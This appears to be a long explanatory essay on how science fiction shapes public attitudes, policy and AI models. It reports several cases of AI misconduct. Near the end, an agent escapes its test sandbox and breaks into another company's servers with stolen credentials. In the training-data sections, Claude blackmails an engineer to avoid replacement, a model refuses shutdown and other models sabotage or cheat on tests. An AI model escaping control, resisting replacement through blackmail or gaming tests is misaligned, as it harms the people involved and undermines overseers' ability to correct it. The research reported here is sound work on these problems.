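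The choice of film probably explains why the effect favoured robots. Frank's robot is useful and good company, and it looks after one man. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention might have had the opposite effect. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it, so even a short story may make a strange machine easier to accept.

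### Rebelling against the rulers

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested dystopian stories with human villains. The main one was *The Hunger Games*, in which a rich capital forces children from poor districts to fight to the death on television. People read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films. The clips began with the heroine taking her sister's place and ended with rebels bombing a dam.

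The first of the three experiments used 272 adults, who saw *The Hunger Games*, a similar series called *Divergent*, or nothing until they had answered the questions. The other two used about 700 students. All participants rated how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The averages below combine all three experiments.

| Action | No story | After *The Hunger Games* |
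|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story didn't affect support for civil disobedience, which was already high, but it raised support for everything more extreme. In their summary on Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the increases as seven to eight percentage points. These figures measure how far the average answer moved along a slider, not how many more people came to favour rebellion. The average person went from thinking armed rebellion was hardly ever justified to thinking it was justified slightly more often.

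Jones and Paris also tested whether other violent material would have the same effect. In the second experiment, some students watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are about cars and crime, and became no more willing than the control group to justify political violence. In the third, some read and watched real news about protests in Thailand, where the police used tear gas and water cannon. The news also had little effect, and students who saw *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violent protest than those who saw the news.

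Jones and Paris attribute the effect to the story's lesson. They may be right, but the comparison materials were also less stirring. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how inspired they felt, people rated *The Hunger Games* clips at 45 and the Thai footage at 18. A rousing film about a just government might also have had some effect. In the third experiment, the gaps between *The Hunger Games* and no story were only 5 points each for violent protest and armed rebellion, and neither was statistically significant.

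Jones and Paris found no sign that gloomy stories make audiences cynical. Trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 among people exposed to *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those exposed to it were no less likely to say that they would sign petitions, volunteer or write to Congress. Their support for open political debate rose slightly, from 77 to 81.

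Many stories about governing systems also have rebels whom the audience wants to win, such as Chip in *This Perfect Day* and the captain in *WALL-E*. These stories may make people more willing to resist a machine without making them more afraid of machines, in which case questions about fear would not detect the effect. But the result from *The Hunger Games* may not apply to stories about governing systems, because its viewers can be angry with the people in charge, while Dick's factories give readers nobody to be angry with.

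### Reading a warning, or meeting the machine

People also form opinions of AI from sources other than fiction. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, one of the same length on its risks, or only a short definition. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The analysis covered about 3,000 people.

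The cheerful article raised the ratings by 0.40 points and the warning lowered them by 0.80. The warning also increased support for government regulation by 0.21 points and slightly reduced trust in science, while the cheerful article did neither. These effects are large for such short articles, but the questions covered subjects people had just read about, and the researchers didn't report whether the effects lasted.

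A single sentence has much less effect. In an earlier experiment, 58 per cent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who read a hopeful sentence and 55 per cent of those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some people also saw pictures, including frightening machines from films. A familiar film image with a line of text seems to have little effect, which is consistent with Carpenter's result for the label.

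*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants were randomly assigned to have a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made them less afraid of the chatbot, and they enjoyed it more, but they also became more realistic about its limits. They were also less afraid of AI in medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative roles, and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

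An article changed people's opinions of AI in general, while a conversation mostly changed their opinion of the chatbot. Part of the difference may come from sample size, since an experiment with 220 people can easily miss a modest effect on general opinions. But more contact may not change general opinions much. In another experiment, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot over five days, and their general attitude to AI stayed the same.

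Using AI is therefore unlikely to simply replace what people have learned from films. Someone can find a chatbot helpful with recipes and still fear a computer that controls missiles, since the chatbot's help with recipes doesn't show whether that computer is safe.

### A day without satellites

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories about dependence on 894 people, although the system in the stories doesn't govern anybody. For one group, an AI program used each person's answers to questions about their life to begin a story in which a cyber-attack on satellites disrupts their day. These participants continued the story, accepting or rejecting the program's suggestions as they typed. A second group all read the same expert-written account of such an attack, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

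Writing about their own day made people feel closer to the risk. Their ratings were 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of people who read the fixed account and 0.90 higher than those of people who wrote about something else. Support for protecting satellites was also higher, by 0.54 and 0.67 in the same comparisons. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.

Subtracting one figure from the other gives a rough estimate of the fixed account's own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, it made the risk seem about 0.52 standard deviations closer but raised support by only about 0.13. Ordinary fiction is much more like the fixed account, because Forster didn't know where his readers worked or how they got there.

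In a companion experiment with 1,007 people, the personal story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to research training. It made the risk feel almost exactly as close as the satellite story did, but support for science funding was only 0.10 standard deviations higher than after unrelated writing, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects among people who knew little about the subject. A story about a power grid run by software might therefore change more minds than one about an issue people have argued over for years.

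Other recent experiments use descriptions of AI with hardly any plot. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people read a list of facts about an invented AI called Corion, which had feelings and moods in one version, and then a short account of its working day. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a "Doomsday" group read articles about severe risks to society. These designs can isolate one feature of a machine, such as whether it has feelings, which a whole film can't. But they leave out the suspense and characters that are supposed to make fiction persuasive.

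### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people a story about a governing system. Frank's robot looks after one old man, people run the capital in *The Hunger Games*, and the satellites make no decisions about anyone's life. None of the experiments on stories followed people for more than about two weeks, which is far too short to test cultivation.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suggest a reason for such gaps. They want researchers to simulate future technologies and randomly assign people to different versions of the future, but they think experimenters avoid this work because it is hard to show that the results are valid. For example, a volunteer who spends an hour pretending that a computer rations her food knows that she can eat normally afterwards.

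Testing a film would be easier. Researchers could show *Colossus: The Forbin Project* to one group and an equally gripping film without computers to another. A third group could see a version of the story in which generals seize the missiles, to test whether the machine makes a difference. Researchers should ask specific questions, such as who should be able to overrule a computer that runs the water supply and whether people would accept a less reliable supply to keep the power to overrule it, rather than whether people like AI. They could ask again a year later. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

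The effect of growing up with these stories is much harder to test. Researchers would have to keep a randomly chosen half of a large group of children away from science fiction for ten years, and those children would still hear about the stories at school.

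## Cases where fiction entered policy and public debate

On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by breaking into a military computer. Fifteen months later, he signed a classified directive on computer security. Historians have to rely on documents and people's memories to judge whether the film led to the directive.

Accounts of these cases can show what a president said about a film and what his staff did next, but rarely what they would have done without it. A president who watched one film a week for eight years would see about 400. Because people write about the one that mattered and forget the others, the accounts also cannot show how often films have such effects.

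### A computer that cannot tell a game from a war

At the start of *WarGames*, missile officers receive orders to launch without knowing it is a drill, and more than a fifth of them fail to turn their keys. The military therefore replaces them with a computer, WOPR, which constantly simulates nuclear wars to learn how to win them. David Lightman, a schoolboy, reaches WOPR by accident while using his computer to dial phone numbers in search of a games company. He gets in through a backdoor its designer left, picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games and takes the Soviet side.

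David's simulated attack appears on the screens of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), where officers mistake it for a real one. He switches off his computer, but WOPR goes on playing. When he later asks it whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" Its objective is to win, and real missiles would achieve that as well as imaginary ones. By the end, the officers know that no Soviet missiles are coming, but WOPR is still working out the codes to launch American ones. David gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war scenario it knows and gives up.

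In *WarGames*, the military removes its launch officers because some of them wouldn't fire, but an officer who can refuse is also the last person who might notice that the attack is simulated.

### From Camp David to NSDD-145

Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs Reagan's response to the film *WarGames* from interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library. Reagan saw the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, he put down his notes and asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom were trying not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told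 him "the problem is much worse than you think".

Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for years. One was Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute. In 1967 he had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into computers that shared a network. Ware had also helped the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who doubted that a military computer could be reached by telephone. He told them that such a computer was supposed to be closed to outside callers, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a way in.

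Donald Latham, the official who prepared Vessey's answer, was an old friend of Ware's. He also knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that others could do the same to America. Ware told the writers that it could happen, and Latham, through Vessey, told the president much the same. The film gave the government no new information about its computers, but it brought to a president's attention a concern that experts had held for sixteen years without getting it that far.

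The film plays a smaller part in the government's own papers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft with a covering note by a CIA official. The official explained that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications policy. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and worked from a text the NSA had prepared. The official thought that adding computers changed the policy's scope significantly and that the NSA's new role was controversial. Neither the film nor the president's question appears in the note.

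That silence is weak evidence, since an official circulating a draft doesn't need to explain where the idea came from. The timing fits Kaplan's account well, and the addition of computers is what one would expect if someone had taken Reagan's question seriously. But the NSA had its own reasons to want a wider policy. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, also pressed for revised federal guidance, and a House subcommittee produced a report on computer security and privacy in April 1984.

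| Link in the chain | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan saw the film and asked about it | Interviews and library papers, with a roomful of witnesses | Strong |
| His question produced Vessey's answer | Participants' accounts, which name the official who prepared it | Fairly strong |
| The answer led to the directive | The order of events, and the addition of computers to an older policy | Moderate |
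| There would have been no such directive without the film | Very little, since several bodies already wanted one | Weak |

Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), named the director of the NSA as national manager for the security of these systems and kept the programmes begun under the 1977 policy. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. The directive's wording is milder, since the government was to encourage and advise private firms, and to assist them where appropriate. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, still didn't want a spying agency involved with Americans' computers, and he got a law passed that overrode the directive.

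*WarGames* most likely sped up a change that was already coming, and perhaps broadened it. Even that is remarkable, since Kaplan himself says that films rarely influence policy. Retellings of the story may not be additional evidence, though. MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, for example, takes the scene of Reagan's question from Kaplan's book.

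The same article credits the film's star, Matthew Broderick, with "the lack of accidental nuclear wars", presumably as a joke. The usual version of the story misses the distinction between two dangers in *WarGames*: a stranger can get into a military computer, and a computer with control of the missiles can't tell a game from a war. NSDD-145 deals only with break-ins and eavesdropping. Its published text doesn't limit what a computer may decide or require that a person be able to stop it. Reagan's question, at least as Kaplan glosses it, was also about intruders. Locking David out would have prevented the crisis in the film but left WOPR in charge of the missiles. So the best-documented case of a film about a governing system affecting policy isn't really about the governing system.

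### Campaigners and killer robots

Reagan had to explain a film that nobody else in the room had seen, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons face the difficulty that almost everyone knows *The Terminator*, even people who haven't seen it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was launched in April 2013 under the leadership of Human Rights Watch to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack people without human control. Charli Carpenter's surveys found that the words "killer robots" made almost no difference to public opinion. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she also interviewed leading campaigners at length and attended important events as a participant. She wrote that scholars of international relations often claimed that popular culture affects world politics but rarely tested this by observation.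 She was especially interested in "constitutive" theories, which hold that stories supply the ideas people use to understand a subject and can therefore matter without pushing anyone into a decision.

The order of events in Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) doesn't fit the charge that campaigners took a fear from Hollywood and promoted it to the press. By 2007, journalists were comparing real military robots to the Terminator and to the robots of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. In 2008 Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters that he could see no way for a robot to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. He and other scientists and philosophers formed a committee and asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction.

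The films seem to have held the campaign back, which is not the effect its critics had in mind. Nobody can say how much of the six years between the scientists' first warnings and the launch was due to campaign groups' fear of looking silly, since such groups turn down causes for many reasons. Carpenter's evidence also comes partly from campaigners, who would like people to think that their concerns came from the law and not from the cinema. But admitting that they turned the scientists away for fear of looking silly is unflattering, which makes their account easier to believe.

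After taking up the issue, the campaigners chose the name their critics would have used anyway. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, explained the choice to Carpenter with a lesson from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". His use of one piece of fiction to explain how to deal with another is some evidence for constitutive theories. Apart from the name, the campaigners mostly avoided references to films. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and with diplomats and military lawyers they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

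Carpenter watched campaigners against autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons. No campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction favoured the weapons and wanted to portray the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead, which Carpenter took as a dig at the campaigners. *The Wall Street Journal* ran "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" over a still from *RoboCop*.

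Carpenter's observations in the room are better evidence than what people told her about their motives, but they cover only the room, and campaigners were less strict about avoiding science fiction elsewhere. Mary Wareham, who co-ordinated the campaign, said that its first press release had made clear that "we're not talking about the Terminator". Yet the bibliography of Carpenter's 2016 article lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on that of Human Rights Watch. Carpenter points out that newspaper editors often add film references to campaigners' articles against their wishes, but that doesn't explain the references on the campaigners' own websites.

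Fiction certainly gave the concern about autonomous weapons a vocabulary. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, gave the name "the Terminator conundrum" to the problem of machines that could kill before people had agreed on rules for them. He could have stated the problem without the film, though fewer people would have remembered it. The claim that fiction created the concern is much weaker. Sharkey's argument about civilians depends on what sensors and software can do, and it would be just as good if there were no films about robots. Films may still have made scientists readier to think about the subject, and interviews can hardly rule that out.

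Carpenter (2013) notes in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that American films and television include many kinds of armed robots, many of them decent, yet people who argue about real weapons keep citing the ones that rebel. She suspects that these people already worry about letting machines kill and pick the stories that match, so their choice of fiction may reflect their fears rather than cause them. This is a good objection to treating a reference's popularity as proof of its influence, although the rebellious robots also appear in some of the most famous films, which could explain why people cite them.

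The campaign's name has had a drawback. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) argues that the term "killer robots", which both academics and journalists use, seems to encourage editors to illustrate the subject with stock pictures of red-eyed humanoids. Real autonomous weapons needn't look like people, so someone who expects a metal soldier may not recognise a drone, or a program that picks targets, as something the campaigners want to ban.

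### Pictures of the Terminator

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said the letter was "not ominous at all" even at its most ominous, but CNET and the BBC gave it alarming headlines. The institute has also complained about the evil-looking armed robots that often accompany articles on AI risk, because they direct attention to bodies and malice, when a dangerous system would need only an internet connection.

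When Elon Musk and more than a hundred other technology leaders warned against autonomous weapons in August 2017, EUobserver found that many outlets had illustrated the news with stills from the *Terminator* films or *RoboCop*. BBC's *Why Terminator* describes outlets that used *Terminator* stills even for fairly small technical advances. AI professor Joanna Bryson told the BBC that she skips such pictures as she would advertisements, and Neil Lawrence, also an AI professor, said he assumes that the articles are clickbait. Bryson would rather see photographs of the cubicles where people develop the systems, because she thinks the press treats AI as something dug out of the ground when it is a technology that people use to do things. The BBC's reporter admits that she has a point, but asks whether the reader would have clicked on the article without a picture of a killer robot.

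The basic worry about advanced AI is that machines may become more powerful than people and may have different goals. *The Terminator* contains both ideas, and almost everyone knows the story, so some people who share the worry think it is foolish to keep telling the public that the danger is nothing like the film. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, whose subtitle refers to a lesson from the Terminator's killer robots, is on the same side of the argument.

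Neither side has much direct evidence. The complaint that films distract comes mainly from experts who are tired of the pictures, and experiments that showed people frightening film machines alongside a line of text found little effect on their opinions. The historical cases are more informative. Ware's warning had gone largely unheeded since 1967 when a retold film plot prompted a president to ask about it, which supports the view that stories help people discuss an abstract danger. But disarmament groups were so worried about seeming to believe a film that they turned down a request for help, and their opponents in Geneva used films to belittle them.

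The cases differ partly because Reagan asked a question that someone could investigate, and he had an answer in a week. Readers who see a still of the Terminator above a news story have no specific question to look into.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, journalists covered an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. An Associated Press article published by WTOP News, *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), reports that 22 July was nicknamed "Skynet Day". The article opens by remarking that James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*, warned us, and suggests that Skynet now looks more like a forecast. It later reassures readers that Skynet "is not at hand".

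*Terminator 2* dated Skynet's attack to 29 August 1997, and no such attack happened. Cameron probably wasn't trying to forecast anything, since the article repeats the story that the idea came to him in a feverish dream. It also quotes his recent opinions on military AI, including that it leaves no chance to de-escalate. He may be right, but making the film gave him an audience for this view without giving him any special evidence for it.

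The article also compares the incident to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door, and to the alien queen in *Aliens* that learns to use a lift. These comparisons are surprisingly apt, because they imply only that something got out by doing what its keepers hadn't expected. The comparison with HAL implies an intention to murder, which nothing in the account of the break-in supports, and the one with Skynet implies an intention to exterminate everybody. The incident closely fits the Future of Life Institute's complaint, since the agent had no body and needed only a way onto the internet.

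*WarGames*, which the article doesn't mention, would have been a better choice than any of them. Like WOPR, OpenAI's agent was carrying out an exercise when it affected the real world. A reader who started from *WarGames* rather than *The Terminator* would be less likely to ask whether the agent hated us and more likely to ask how the test was set up, how it was scored and why the agent could get out.

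A poor comparison can also hide who is responsible. The same article quotes a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The comparison is meant to condemn Lavender, but it shifts blame from military officers to the machine, because Skynet chooses and kills its victims itself. Israel's military says that its analysts, along with senior officers, independently examine the targets before an attack. If that account is accurate, people make the final decision, and any haste in the checks is also their choice. "A Taste of Armageddon", where the computers only list the dead, is closer to Lavender in that respect.

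Nothing in the article suggests that the films changed how anyone responded to the break-in. Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, didn't refer to a film when he told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

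## AI models trained on stories about AI

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said it believed that Claude had learned blackmail from text about evil machines. If so, stories about machines could have effects that surveys of human audiences would not detect. The idea is plausible, and researchers have tested parts of it, but they have not shown that science fiction caused the blackmail.

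### Predicting what an AI would do

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. The pretrained model can continue a recipe, a sonnet or a court judgment, but it has not been trained to be helpful. Developers then train it further, usually on sample conversations and with rewards for good answers, until it replies like a polite assistant.

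Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 passages in which somebody tries to switch off an AI, and in 60 of them the AI fights back. A model that has only learned to predict text should continue a similar passage with a fight about 60 per cent of the time. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI and is about to be replaced, it may respond as the AIs in those passages do. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner discussed the possibility that people's warnings about AI misbehaviour would help to cause it, under the name *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

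*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) offered an early clue by estimating how much individual training passages contributed to particular answers. In one answer, the AI refused to be shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one of the most influential passages for that answer was a scene in which HAL says how much it enjoys working with human beings, while a man keeps his hand near the cutoff switch. Another followed a man about to pass out in the hot sun. HAL is friendly in that scene and the other passage is about a person, so a model may pick up a reluctance to die from many kinds of writing, not only from stories about murderous computers.

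### Four mixtures of text

Tracing one answer can't show how a model would have behaved with different training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of documents, written by other AI models, about AIs facing a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

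The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values, which is the misaligned choice. The new documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers held back another 1,503, drawn from a textbook on AI safety, to test whether any effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had been through the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

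| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents had never covered. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. Chance might explain a six-point gap, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

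The evidence that bad examples have an effect is less convincing. Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. That doesn't prove that the models were guessing, since a model could consistently make the aligned choice in about half the scenarios and the misaligned choice in the rest. But a rise to 51 per cent is weak evidence that a model has learned to misbehave, and the rate did not rise on the held-out scenarios.

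Timing made a great difference. When the researchers added about a tenth as many bad examples at the very end of pretraining, misaligned choices rose to 74 per cent on the covered scenarios and 68 per cent on the others. Bad examples can therefore teach bad behaviour, at least if they come last. Science fiction usually doesn't come last, because it is scattered throughout the web text.

The results also don't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a model copies each behaviour in proportion to how often AIs show it in the training text. The researchers wrote roughly 2,800 good documents and 2,800 bad ones for each covered scenario. If ordinary web text already held 700 relevant passages, with misbehaviour in 45 per cent of them, adding the good documents would cut that share to 9 per cent, which matches the observed rate. Adding the bad ones would raise it to 89 per cent, but the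 observed rate was 51 per cent.

### What the filter removed

The second model is the most relevant to real science fiction because it shows the effect of removing text written by people. Its misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Removing stories about fictional AIs like Skynet may explain that 14-point drop.

But the filter removed much more than fiction about evil machines. It discarded any document that named a famous evil machine such as Skynet, named OpenAI or an organisation working on AI safety, used a technical term such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, most often because of technical terms. One discarded text was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. The 14 points therefore reflect the combined effect of removing fiction, safety research,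 news and computer science, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

The filtered model did worse than the ordinary model on a personality test, scoring higher for undesirable traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model hadn't learned well how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

The researchers tested fiction separately, but only fiction about good machines. One set of stories added a kind AI to old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast artificial companion. Another set described a virtuous being identified only by an invented symbol. Both sets did much worse than the documents about specific temptations. The second set helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, but they describe the results for stories as negative.

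They suggest that fiction spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not connect a story about a raft on the Mississippi with a decision about its own successor. The successful documents were also much more like the test. These results make it harder to assume that fiction is the most powerful part of what a model learns about AI. Stories about wicked machines may not be equally weak, though, since a murderous computer is usually central to its plot and the stakes are high.

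### Further training, and an attempt to repeat the result

Developers normally train models further after pretraining before releasing them, so the last column of the table matters most in practice. The model trained on good examples still did best after this further training. The model trained on bad examples came second, with 21 per cent against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text, which suggests that bad examples don't simply make models bad.

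Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of misbehaviour may be easier to train out of it, because it can recognise what to avoid. That might be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and one result doesn't fit. Models that got their bad examples late in pretraining still made misaligned choices about 42 per cent of the time, well above the rate for the ordinary model. The good examples also gave no lasting protection. When the researchers trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, they all began to give alarming answers on other subjects.

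The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini, much more capable than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

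On the original two-choice scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The pattern mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. When the copies had to carry out tasks, including coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail test. The copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs behaved best, as the theory predicts. But the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs also behaved better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, and that this mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. It also warns that such documents might just make a model better at recognising a test.

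This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that training on stories about wicked AIs makes a model blackmail people. It isn't decisive, because all three copies had already been trained on ordinary internet text, including stories, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more.

Some of the evidence has also had more outside checking than the rest. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists *Alignment Pretraining* among its 2026 posters, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their studies on their own research blogs. However, OpenAI had no obvious reason to want a negative result, and it calls its experiments preliminary.

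### How Claude came to blackmail an engineer

Anthropic ran the original blackmail test before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a scenario with a fictional company and fictional people, the model learned that another AI system was going to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the designers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later reported similar behaviour in other developers' models, according to Euronews (2026).

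A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it. Training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers favour the explanation that Claude's safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test Claude was acting on its own and could send emails. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in a story would. Behaviour kept improving when they gave experimental models more training with rewards, which is reasonable evidence against the first explanation, that the rewards were the problem.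 It is much weaker evidence against the second, that the behaviour was a side effect of training, because this training was specifically meant to make the models harmless, and the side effect could have come from training in coding or other skills.

In another test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a random name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model was freer to play other characters under other names. But it doesn't show where those other characters came from, and the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

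Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories, written by an AI, were plainly fictional and weren't about blackmail. After training on 14 million tokens of them, the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. In a later experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Misbehaviour fell to between about a third and three-quarters of its level with the earlier documents alone.

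Kutasov and colleagues' most quoted result is a fall in the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This followed training on a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution, so the fall can't all be credited to fiction. They also don't know what made the stories work. They think the emphasis on mental health mattered, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

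The researchers also found a more efficient remedy than fiction. They trained a model on conversations in which a person faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to a few per cent at most, averaged over three tests. This drop can't be compared directly with the fall from 65 to 19 per cent because the starting points differ. About 10,000 examples of an AI simply resisting temptation, in situations much like the tests, lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. Explaining why an action is right seems to have worked better than just showing it.

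### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Anthropic was cautious about the cause. In a post on X quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*, the company wrote "we believe" that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that later training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either. The hypothesis is about internet text, which includes news, forum arguments and research papers as well as fiction.

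*Teaching Claude Why* says that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but the study contains no experiment that separates the effect of science fiction from that of other influences. Press coverage was more definite. The Next Web (2026) listed Reddit threads about Skynet, fan fiction about HAL and earnest articles about misalignment, then concluded that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), mentioned only the fiction and omitted the "most likely".

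The study's main experiment showed that training on good stories helps AI models, but it didn't prove that bad stories caused the harm. Good stories may help just as much when a model has never been trained on bad ones.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay posted on an AI risk forum, makes much the same objection. *Hyperstition* here means the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to create it. The author accepts that models pick up behaviour from pretraining, but sees no evidence that this behaviour came from text about evil AI in particular. In the discussion that follows, the author offers two other explanations for Claude's blackmail. Claude might have behaved like a disgruntled employee from one of the many stories in which people blackmail each other, or its later training might have given it a weak drive for power, which it pursued through blackmail.

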